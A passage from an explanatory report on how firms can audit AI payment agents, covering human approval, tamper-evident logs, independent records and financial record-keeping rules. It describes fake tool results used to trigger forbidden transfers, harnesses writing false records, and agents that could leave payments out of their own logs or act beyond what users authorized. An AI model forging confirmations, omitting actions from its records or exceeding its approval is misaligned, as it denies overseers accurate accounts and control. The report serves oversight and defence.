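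Uchibeke's contest shows how this could go wrong. In 103 of the attacks, people pasted in a fake tool result stating that the system had already verified the recipient. These attacks led to 112 of the 140 forbidden transfers. The separate check stopped them because it ignored the conversation and compared the recipient with an approved list. There is no such list for confirming that a particular parcel has arrived, so a check that relied on the agent's report of delivery could let a payment through on a forged receipt.

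Some rules are also hard to write down. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, points out that experienced employees know why spending rules exist and when to make exceptions, and that companies have never formalised much of this knowledge. Ten purchases may each be within the limits but together leave a company dependent on one supplier. An experienced clerk might hesitate over the $250,000 release because the seller was new and had been pressing for early payment, even if no rule mentioned either fact.

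Supporters of these designs can accept most of this. Fatmi explicitly leaves out of scope whether the agent's interpretation is correct. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* distinguishes between what software can enforce (such as a limit), what someone can only vouch for (such as delivery), and what remains a human judgment (such as whether the limit was sensible).

Even so, it helps to know who made the judgment and where. The firm could accept the delivery field only from the carrier or the buyer, not from the agent. The amount, the recipient and the policy version would still be controlled even if the delivery claim was false. The firm can also write down some of the unwritten rules, such as a cap on total payments to a new seller in its first month.

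For the remainder, the firm could have a second model compare each payment with a plain statement of the policy's purpose. If that model can send payments to a reviewer but can't approve any that the rules block, its mistakes may waste the firm's time and perhaps lose it some goodwill, but they can't release money. The model may still miss what the experienced clerk would have noticed.

The firm should also record who supplied each input to the check. For the release at 14:23:07, the entry would have read "delivery verified: yes; declared by: payment agent". Anyone reviewing the design could then have seen from a single test payment that the check relied on the agent's own declaration.

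## What does a human approval prove?

If a person had reviewed the $250,000 release, the log would probably contain the word "approved". That word can stand for several things:

- a confirmation, meaning that someone clicked a button or typed "yes" in the agent's own interface
- a grant, meaning that a separate system, such as an authorization server, issued and recorded a permission
- understanding, meaning that a person knew what they were agreeing to

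The head of payments presumably wanted understanding. A log can contain only confirmations and grants, and a grant is much better evidence.

### Why a confirmation is not enough

The agent's harness usually records the human's confirmation, so a faulty harness could log a click that nobody made or attach a real click to the wrong payment.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose a rule against relying on such entries. Their draft now continues as the AI Identity Management System, or AIMS, in a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. According to the July text published by the IETF (2026), confirmations that an agent collects while it works "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent has to tie each one to a grant from the authorization server. For a payment, this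 could work as follows:

1. The agent asks the authorization server for permission to make the payment.
2. The server contacts the reviewer directly, for instance through an authenticator app on their phone.
3. The reviewer approves or refuses there, so the agent never handles their login.
4. If the reviewer approves, the server records a grant and issues a token, which the agent presents to the payment service.

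The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty. It notes that the existing protocol for contacting the user doesn't fit well with confirmations in the middle of a task, which is when a payment agent would need them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum by recording "release payment: approved" without the seller or the $250,000.

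### Two emails and two payments

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* illustrates the difference with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. Under the firm's policy, the agent may send an attachment outside the firm only after a signed-in person approves a grant that names the recipient and contains the attachment's hash.

Three separately written records agree about the email tx-19. The agent's log refers to a grant, the authorization server recorded that a user had approved that grant for this recipient and attachment, and the mail gateway recorded that the same attachment was delivered to the same address. The email complied with the policy.

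For tx-23, an email to a press address, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its chat interface. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the server has no grant for it. If the server's log is complete, the email violated the policy. The user may still have clicked "yes" and meant it, but the firm's only evidence of that is the agent's own log.

In payments, the payee and the amount are the details that matter. The table shows two hypothetical versions of the $250,000 release. In the actual case, nobody reviewed the payment beforehand.

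| | Release with a grant, like tx-19 | Release with only a confirmation, like tx-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | Names a grant | "Confirmed in chat by the head of payments" |
| Authorization server | The head of payments approved $250,000 to the seller's account | No grant |
| Bank | Paid $250,000 to that account | Paid $250,000 to that account |
| Did a person approve this payment beforehand? | Yes, according to a record the agent didn't write | Only the agent's log says so |

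The grant has to state both the amount and the account. If it named the seller but no amount, the head of payments might have approved $25,000. Without the account, someone could have changed where the money went after the approval. Firms already apply a similar control to human staff when they have one person approve a payment and another make it, and record the approval independently.

Vague approvals also cause errors when software has to determine what they cover. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that decides whether its coding agent may run a command. The check let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A payment checker could similarly treat a "yes, go ahead" given for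 an earlier order as approval for a later one.

### When software ignores the decision

Even a precise approval has no effect if the software ignores it. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether agents carried out what people approved and stopped what people rejected. They checked each system's resulting state, such as whether an order still existed, rather than relying on the agent's report.

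The study covered three layers. At the model layer, three models handled retail tasks and had to request every approved action. At the harness layer, the software had to pause for a decision and then carry it out. At the workflow layer, the researchers ran publicly shared automations built with the tool n8n to see whether pressing "Reject" stopped the action.

| Layer | Approved but not carried out | Rejected but carried out |
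|---|---|---|
| Model, paired decisions | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Model, larger set of approvals | 68 of 3,300 | Not tested |
| Harness (CrewAI) | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Workflow (n8n) | Excluded from the comparison | 4 of 59 |

Some of the model failures were arguably good behaviour, such as when one agent asked again because the price of an exchange had changed. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, had a scheduling fault. It saved the approval but, after certain pauses, never put the approved step back in the queue. These rates don't estimate how often deployed systems fail, because Deng and colleagues chose situations likely to reveal faults.

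Their banking tests are closest to the payments case. In one, a person approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used part of the reserve, but the harness still made the transfer in all four runs with each of the three models. In another test, the person withdrew the approval and approved a different transfer. The harness made the old transfer before it processed the new message, again in all four runs per model. In both cases, an investigator would find a genuine approval that no longer applied when the money moved.

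Three of the four faulty n8n workflows never checked which button the reviewer had pressed. As long as reviewers keep approving, the log of such a workflow looks correct, with an approval at 14:20 and a payment at 14:23. The firm has to reject a test payment and check that no money leaves to find out whether the approval controls the payment.

### How carefully do people approve?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. Most of the recent figures on it come from programmers using coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

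Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is stronger evidence. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support a product change. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a manager approving $250,000. Even so, the drop suggests that a person who approves payments for hours may become less likely to refuse a bad one.

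Many users stop deciding on each request separately. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than greater trust in the agent.

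Automatic approval has had real costs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the user had approved a request that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (A few reports involved both.)

A payment log should therefore distinguish a person's click from an automatic approval. If a setting approved the payment, the decision traces back to whoever turned that setting on. In the payments case, that would again be the operations staff.

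### One payment at a time or a batch?

The obvious remedy is to have a person approve every payment, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some support for this. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day, during which the agent attempted seven actions they hadn't requested. Participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of these, while those who set rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points fewer.

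The standing rules themselves allowed few of the unrequested actions. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Of those asked under a standing rule, 61% approved an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass, compared with 32% of those asked to approve every action. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't identify what caused the difference. It also tested broad rules about kinds of action, such as spending money, rather than approval of a specific list of payments.

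Good arguments support such a list. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that approving every action separately may invite automation bias, while a grant for a limited batch can still be checked item by item. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this: the users who approved 97% of single requests rejected 39% of the agent's plans. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 releases a day would take a reviewer about nine hours, and few people would still read carefully by the end.

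A list can also reveal a problem that single approvals hide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows what the agent put in the file. Similarly, five releases of $150,000 to a new seller might each look ordinary, but a list would show that the firm was about to pay that seller $750,000.

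The timing of the review matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy et al., 2025) tested agents that asked for confirmation at selected points during a task. Of the 48 participants, 81% preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time because errors were caught before the agent built on them. A check at the end is even less useful for payments, because the money may already have been sent.

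A batch grant should list every payee and amount, and the reviewer should have the delivery evidence for each item. If the grant instead covers "all verified deliveries this week", it becomes a standing mandate, and the agent again decides what counts as verified. The firm could reasonably approve small releases in batches and still review the $250,000 release separately.

### What the record could add

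Hossain and colleagues also measured how much the approval screen affects people's decisions. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the screen and had them make a total of 960 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
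| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall consequence | 24.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two screens could be due to chance, but the overall trend is clear. An approval proves more if the reviewer had the relevant facts, so the firm should keep an exact copy of the screen the reviewer saw.

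What the reviewer decided about the $250,000 release also depends on what the screen showed. If it showed only "delivery verified, confidence 0.87", the reviewer approved the payment, but the agent had interpreted the evidence. If it showed the carrier's scan, the buyer's message and both possible readings of that message, the reviewer had a chance to interpret it personally.

In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose storing a reviewer's decision together with the evidence the reviewer saw. Before an irreversible action runs, a separate program checks the stored decision against the item approved, the policy version and the steps the software took. They tested the design on synthetic plans and existing traces, so it isn't yet clear how well it works in daily use.

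The firm could also record how long the screen was open, whether the reviewer opened the buyer's conversation, and which alternatives the screen offered, such as "hold" or "call the buyer". An approval after two seconds would be hard to defend, but a long review time proves little because the reviewer may have been away from the screen. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw the full log took longer than those who saw the rearranged facts and still approved more unsafe requests.

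A short written reason would help more, especially if the reviewer had to explain why the buyer's message counted as receipt. The firm could also add fake payments with obvious faults to the queue, much as Anthropic did, and measure how many each reviewer catches. This would show how attentive a reviewer usually is, but not what they understood about this payment, because someone who catches 95% of the fakes may still have misread the buyer's message.

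But a reviewer's poor understanding doesn't necessarily invalidate the permission. If the head of payments approves a release without reading it, the firm still knows who allowed the payment, but nobody considered whether the goods had arrived.

### If a manager approves the payment afterwards

Suppose the head of payments hears about the release at 15:10 and clicks "approve". Even if this legally counts as ratification, it doesn't change whether the payment complied with the $100,000 policy, which required a review beforehand.

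After a payment has been made, a manager might also sensibly accept it even if they would never have approved it in advance, because their options have changed. Before 14:23:07, a reviewer could easily have held the money and phoned the buyer. At 15:10, the choice is between accepting the payment and trying to get $250,000 back from the seller, perhaps while admitting that the firm's controls had failed.

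The firm should therefore record the later decision as a separate entry, with its own timestamp and a copy of what the head of payments saw, including any complaint from the buyer. If the software instead writes "approved" into the blank approval field, anyone who checks the payment against the policy will wrongly conclude that it complied.

Timestamps can also show the wrong order when the approval and the delivery are close together. In the tx-19 example, the server recorded the approval four seconds before the gateway recorded the delivery, so a five-second difference between their clocks could have reversed the order. The order wouldn't be in doubt if the payment service refused large releases that arrived without a valid grant.

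## Can the record itself be trusted?

A grant on an authorization server is good evidence only if the server's log is accurate and nobody has changed it since. This also applies to the saved signals, the policy decisions and anything else the payments firm might show the buyer. Designers of agent logs often use cryptography to make changes detectable. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), for example, proposes a standard log format that links every record to the one before it. Such links can reveal later changes, but they can't show that the log was complete or accurate to begin with.

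### A log with three entries

A log is tamper-evident if someone who checks it can tell that its entries have changed. The usual method is a hash chain, in which the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry i = H(hash of entry i − 1, content of entry i)

The first entry has no predecessor and uses a fixed value instead. In the small working example in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), that value is the word "GENESIS". A chained version of the payment agent's log might look like this, with fictional hashes much shorter than real ones:

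| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:22:31, carrier's scan says "delivered" | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:22:48, buyer's message says "I see it has arrived" | 7c1e | b409 |
| 3 | 14:23:07, released $250,000 to the seller | b409 | 52fa |

Suppose an employee later changes the message in entry 2 to "I have received the goods". The hash of entry 2 is now different from b409, so an auditor who recomputes the chain finds the break. Deleting entry 2 causes a similar break, because entry 3 still refers to b409.

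An employee who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate every hash after the change, and the new chain will be consistent. A digital signature on each entry prevents this only if the employee can't use the signing key. When the harness signs its own log, anyone who controls the harness usually controls the key as well.

The firm can protect itself by giving the latest hash to an outside party. If its auditor received 52fa at 14:24, a rewritten log would no longer produce that value. The auditor would also notice if entry 3 had disappeared from the end of the log, which the two remaining entries would not reveal. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, acknowledges that only such an outside checkpoint can expose a privileged user who rewrites the entire log. (The same design lets a firm delete personal data without breaking the chain, because the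 chain contains hashes of the data and not the data itself.)

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined every 100 events into a single hash and published each hash on a public blockchain as a checkpoint, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. In tests on artificial workloads, their system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and raised no false alarms. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party. For a firm's internal audits, a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough.

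Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out that tampering goes unnoticed if nobody examines the log. They propose a tree-shaped log that is much easier to check than a simple hash chain. Proving that one event was in a log of 80 million took 3 kilobytes of data with the tree, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

### What a valid chain leaves out

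All these methods protect the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the recorded entries, but not its completeness, meaning that the software recorded every relevant event. If the payment agent had also released $180,000 to another seller at 14:25 and the harness had never written an entry for it, the chain would go straight from entry 3 to the next recorded entry. Every hash would be correct, and the auditor's checkpoint would match, because the missing payment was never part of the calculation.

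Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner call completeness "an explicit non-goal" of their recorder. Amazon Web Services offers a similar guarantee for CloudTrail, which logs activity in its customers' accounts. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail signs a list of log-file hashes every hour, which customers can use to check whether a file has changed since delivery.

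A hash chain can also preserve a false statement. If the harness writes "human review completed, 14:20" when nobody reviewed anything, the hash protects that entry just as it would a true one. Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever submits an event does so honestly. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe the same limit in their early hash-chained log. Their method protects the entries written before an attacker takes over a machine, but afterwards the attacker controls what the machine writes.

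### What makes a claim checkable

The firm might tell its customers, "Every release above $100,000 was reviewed." *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* sets out what an auditor needs to check a statement of this kind. Before anyone looks at the evidence, four things have to be fixed:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, who writes them, and whether the auditor can obtain them
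- the rule for reaching a verdict

The auditor can reach three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one covered action broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every covered action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should say which record is missing. A missing field can make even a single payment undecidable, but supporting a claim about many payments also requires evidence that no payments are missing from the records.

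The paper's central result is a short lemma about histories that leave identical records. Call a method of reaching verdicts sound if it never declares a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted. Now take two possible histories of the same month:

1. In history A, the agent made 40 releases above $100,000, and a person reviewed all of them.
2. In history B, the agent made the same 40 releases and one more that nobody reviewed. It left the extra release out of its log.
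3. An auditor who has only the agent's log receives the same 40 entries in both histories, and so must reach the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in history B, and "contradicted" would be wrong in history A.
5. A sound method must therefore return "undecidable".

Reading the 40 entries more carefully doesn't help, because they contain no difference to find. The paper uses this argument to derive three conditions, all of which the evidence must meet before any sound method can support a claim like the firm's.

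An audit log could omit a release that broke the policy. The obvious way to rule this out is to have a party the agent doesn't control, such as the bank, record every release.

An independent record has to show that a person approved each release, including any details the policy requires, such as the payee and amount. When only the agent records the approval, its log would be the same if nobody had approved anything.

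Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints on the agent's own entries don't show that the log is complete, because they still verify if the agent never records a payment.

The firm's claim is much easier to refute than to support. The auditor can refute it with one release and a complete approval log that contains no approval for that release, even if half the other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor has to account for every release in the period.

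### Checking the firm's claim

"Reviewed" has to mean something that a record can show. The firm could define it to mean that, before the payment, a signed-in person approved a grant naming the seller's account and the amount. The claim could cover every payment above $100,000 that the agent released in the month of the disputed payment. The bank's statement would then list the payments, and the authorization server's log would list the approvals. The table shows what an auditor should conclude from different sets of hypothetical records.

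| Records the auditor has | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log with 40 releases, all marked "approved", and every hash and signature valid | Undecidable | The agent could have left out a release |
| Bank statement with 41 releases; complete server log with no grant for the $250,000 | Contradicted | One release had no approval |
| Bank statement with 41 releases; server log lost for the afternoon of the $250,000 payment; grants for the other 40 | Undecidable | The lost log may have contained the grant |
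| Bank statement with 41 releases; complete server log with a matching earlier grant for each | Supported | Every release is accounted for, provided that the agent can pay only through this account |

If the auditor treated a lost log as proof of a violation, the firm might be blamed for a payment that a manager had properly approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends reporting the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

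The condition in the last row is easy to overlook. If the agent can also pay from a second bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet, even a perfect match with one bank's statement doesn't show whether it made payments elsewhere. The firm would need to list every route the agent can use to move money, or force all payments through one of them.

Making a claim precise can also make it less useful to the people who rely on it. The firm could exclude payments made during outages, or count a batch as reviewed when someone approved it in two seconds. The auditor might correctly find the narrower claim supported while customers still believed the original one. An audit report should therefore print both the original claim and the narrower one.

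The lemma follows almost directly from the definition of a sound method, and it makes strong assumptions that independent writers accurately record everything that passes through them and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. Real auditors also accept less than certainty. They take samples and decide how large an error would matter, and the paper deliberately leaves out both practices. An auditor who had found no discrepancies in five years might reasonably express some confidence in the firm's log without proof that it was complete. But the auditor would need an outside source, such as bank statements, to look for discrepancies.

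### What happened with real agents' records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* presents a constructed case and no experiment. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related question on working software: whether any of 16 agent frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that ran the agent. None did. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only logs that the program itself wrote. A language model examined the frameworks and had to quote the source code for each verdict. A second model from another company also found no framework that qualified.

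The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records in 28 runs. The chain verified in all 28, as the theory predicts, because the records were false from the start and nobody changed them afterwards.

Another test examined whether three language models and a panel of people could recognise altered records. The records came from software tasks, mostly finding and fixing faults in code. Each reader received 115 altered records and the 115 originals, one at a time.

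| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Originals it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude was the best at distinguishing altered records from unaltered ones, but it missed half the alterations. Gemini caught more only because it tended to flag records whether or not they had been altered. More capable models may do better, but a careful alteration can leave an entirely plausible record, and then even an excellent reader cannot detect the change from the record alone.

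Given an unaltered record, the same models identified what had gone wrong in a task in 74% to 91% of runs. But each model overestimated the share of its evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own statements by 18 to 55 percentage points. A reviewer at the payments firm could similarly give a convincing account of the $250,000 release without noticing that almost all of the account came from the agent.

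Checking the records against a second source worked much better. Dai and colleagues ran each agent inside a controlled environment, where a separate program logged every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Software then compared this log with the harness's record, looking for events missing from the record and entries with no corresponding event. In the strictest test, for which the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs began, the software detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

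It also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this or one other kind of rejection left tool calls out of the record, which still looked complete and orderly.

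A similar fault in a payment harness could change who gets the blame. Suppose the model requested a human review and a release in the same reply, and the harness rejected both. If the model then resent only the release request, the log would show no request for review. The firm might retrain or replace the model even though the harness was at fault.

The evidence comes from five coding harnesses and 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each, so the detection rates may not carry over to payment agents. Payments might be easier to check in one respect, because a transfer has an exact amount and a reference number, while a coding agent's record is mostly free text. The researchers also controlled the ledger and assumed that whoever ran the environment was honest, which a firm in a dispute can't ask the buyer to assume.

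### Who else recorded the payment?

A second writer is a party outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same events. Second writers are easier to find in finance, because moving money usually involves another organisation that needs accurate records for its own purposes. The table lists the main candidates.

| Second writer | What its record can show | What it leaves open |
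|---|---|---|
| Bank | The amount, the accounts, the time and the credential used | Whether anyone at the firm reviewed the payment |
| Payment network | That a card payment was approved and settled, and with which merchant | What the customer told the agent to buy |
| Authorization server | Which account approved a grant, when, and for what payee and amount | Whether the approver understood the evidence |
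| Merchant | The order, the price and the request the agent sent | Whether the goods reached the buyer |
| Public blockchain | The sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the settlement | Who controls the addresses |

Whether the party writing a log counts as independent depends on the dispute. If the head of payments suspects the agent, a log from the firm's own authorization server is good evidence, provided that the team running the agent can't edit it. If the buyer suspects the firm, the same log is weaker evidence because the firm controls it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that, for audit logs generally, an auditor still has to trust an operator who runs the log. Better evidence for the buyer would be the bank's records, or a server log whose checkpoints an outside party had received at the time.

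A source outside the firm can also be unreliable. The seller received the $250,000, so it has a reason to say the goods arrived. The carrier's own tracking history would be better evidence of delivery, although the carrier may not want to admit to a false scan.

The firm should routinely compare its log with the bank's records and look for mismatches in both directions. The agent may have failed to record a transfer that has no log entry, and a log entry with no transfer may be a payment that failed or never happened. Companies already reconcile their accounts with bank statements this way, so the main addition is a shared reference number that connects each transfer to the agent's decision.

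Consumers whose agents deal with many websites have no single statement to compare. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service an agent calls should sign a receipt for the request, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish the encrypted receipt in a public log. Creating a receipt took only about half a millisecond in tests, but services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

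Under this proposal, the owner could also receive an incomplete record. The public log can prove that a particular receipt is in it, but whoever runs the log could return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten would pass every check. To guard against this, the owner could download and search the whole log, or require services to send receipts to several logs run by different organisations. Neither measure would help if the agent had used a service that issues no receipts.

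### What 1,700 blockchain payments revealed

A public blockchain is an unusually strong second record because anyone can read it and no single company can quietly change it. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* also tested how much an outsider could learn from such a blockchain, using 1,700 recent transactions on Base. All were associated with addresses listed as processing payments for x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services.

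Of these, 1,193 qualified for the analysis because they had completed successfully and used a type of transfer in which the payer signs an authorization for a specific amount and recipient. The median payment was 10 cents, and the total was about $471. The disputed $250,000 release is more than 500 times that total.

For the qualifying transactions, an outsider could verify:

- the payer's and payee's addresses
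- the amount
- the period in which the authorization was valid, and its single-use serial number
- whether the payment had settled

The chain did not show who had given the agent its mandate, which policy decision had allowed the payment, or whether the payee had delivered anything. It also didn't establish that an AI agent had made the payment, since a person or an ordinary script could have used the same protocol. The sample was not random, so it can't show how common agent payments are, but a larger sample would lack the same information because these transactions don't record it.

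A firm can add some of this information by publishing the hash of a mandate or a policy version with each payment. A program on the blockchain could also refuse any transfer that lacked the required number of approvals. The carrier could publish a signed delivery statement on the blockchain, but someone would still have to check whether the parcel was at the buyer's door.

### Events and reasons

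If the payments firm had used all of these sources, it could establish beyond serious doubt that $250,000 left its account at 14:23:07 and went to this seller, and that no one had approved a grant for the payment. But the second writers in the table could not explain why the agent treated "I see it has arrived" as confirmation of receipt, because none of them took part in that decision.

The company that provides the model comes closest, if it stores the requests it receives. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and every copy matched their own ledger exactly. The investigator could use such a copy to check what text the payment agent's model received, whether that text included the $100,000 rule, and what the model wrote in reply, even if the firm had since lost or edited its log.

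The provider's copy doesn't show whether the evidence given to the model was true. If the harness had given the model a false delivery scan, the provider would have an accurate copy of the false scan. Dai and colleagues tested a harness that gave its own model false information, and the log of messages contained the same falsehood as the harness's record. Their ledger exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs where this happened, because it had separately recorded how the test program ended. For the $250,000 release, the investigator would have to ask the carrier for the original scan. An exact copy of the model's written reasoning also has the same weaknesses as the original.

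## Which records do laws and payment rules already require?

Banks, authorization servers and model providers can supply evidence in a dispute only if they have kept it, and many organisations keep records mainly because a law or contract requires them to. Most of the rules that apply to financial firms predate AI agents. The most detailed rules cover securities trading, where software has made decisions for decades. These trading rules don't apply to a payment for goods, but they show what regulators ask for when no person chose the individual transaction.

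### Naming the algorithm behind a trade

Under MiFID II, the EU's framework for investment services, and its companion regulation, investment firms must report their trades to a regulator, normally by the end of the next working day. They must also keep order and transaction data for five years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) specifies what these reports must contain. If the firm rather than its client chose the trade, the report must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. It must also identify the person or algorithm that decided how to execute the trade. The stated reason is that either may be responsible for market abuse, such as price manipulation.

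Suppose an investment firm trades with its own money through an agent much like the payment agent. At 14:23:07 the agent reads an ambiguous company announcement and buys $250,000 of shares. A separate program picks the exchange. The report would include these entries, with invented codes:

- Buyer: the firm's legal entity identifier
- Investment decision: AGENT07
- Execution: ROUTER3
- Trade: the shares, quantity, price and time

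Under guidance from October 2016, reproduced by Better Regulation (2016), a firm trading on its own account should always fill in the second entry, except for orders that another firm has passed on. The firm therefore could not leave the entry blank just because no human had decided anything.

AGENT07 identifies the program far better than "agent released payment" does. The identifier must be unique to one set of code or trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently, so a regulator could find every trade the agent had made. But the identifier doesn't show who set the agent's limits, what those limits were, or how the agent interpreted the announcement, so the regulator would have to ask the firm.

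It is also unclear when an agent built on a language model becomes a new algorithm. Staff can change its behaviour by editing its instructions, and a vendor can do so by updating the model, without changing the firm's own code. If the firm kept using the identifier AGENT07 after such changes, agents that behave quite differently would appear in its reports as one.

When several people make an investment decision, the firm must use criteria set in advance to determine who is primarily responsible. It must do the same when people and algorithms share the execution. But the regulation has no such rule for an investment decision that a person and an algorithm make together, such as when a manager clicks "approve" on an agent's suggestion. The report then names either the person or the algorithm, but not both.

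The reporting rules have stronger requirements for completeness. Firms must regularly reconcile their trading records with samples from the regulator or, if there are none, with the reports they have already submitted. They must also promptly tell the regulator about any trade they failed to report. These rules don't require a payments firm to check its agent's log in this way.

### Records about the software and the order

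The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers firms that trade by algorithm. They must record when each material change to their trading software was made, who made it, who approved it and what it changed. High-frequency traders must also keep detailed records of their orders for five years. The payments firm has no such change record for its $500,000 limit. Even a trading firm might argue that a threshold is a setting and not part of the software, so it should decide in advance which settings count as material.

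In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker-dealer must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long it must keep them. The record of a customer's order includes the terms, the account, the times and the employee responsible for the account. The firm must also mark any order it placed at its own discretion. It must keep order records and business communications for at least three years, and its main ledgers for six. Electronic records must either be impossible to overwrite or have an audit trail of every change and deletion.

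The discretion mark shows that the firm, not the customer, chose the trade, but it doesn't show why. The duty to keep communications could preserve a customer's original words, which would help an investigator judge how an agent interpreted them. It is less clear whether a prompt that one program sends to another counts as a business communication.

FINRA applies its existing rules to AI as it does to other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions and where a human should review them. It also warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. FINRA does not prescribe which fields an agent's log must contain.

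### Which rules reach the $250,000 release?

The firm's bank probably has the clearest duty to keep records. Under a US rule against money laundering, a bank that sends a transfer of $3,000 or more must generally keep a record for five years. The record contains the customer's name and address, the amount, the date, any payment instructions, the recipient's bank and whatever details of the recipient came with the order. The bank could show that the payments firm ordered the transfer and where the money went, but the rule doesn't require the bank to find out whether an agent was involved.

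The EU's AI Act requires logging only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

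Article 12 describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but it lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified a match.

The two main financial uses on the high-risk list are assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life or health insurance. Releasing held money to a seller is neither, so the payment agent is probably not high-risk. That could change if the firm also let the agent decide which buyers could pay later.

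Even for listed uses, the high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

### What Visa asks agent providers to keep

Card networks can move faster than legislators because they bind their participants by contract. Visa and Mastercard both issued rules or guidance on agents' payments in 2026, according to the Goodwin note, which Mondaq republished. Visa requires a company that provides paying agents to:

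- register with the network
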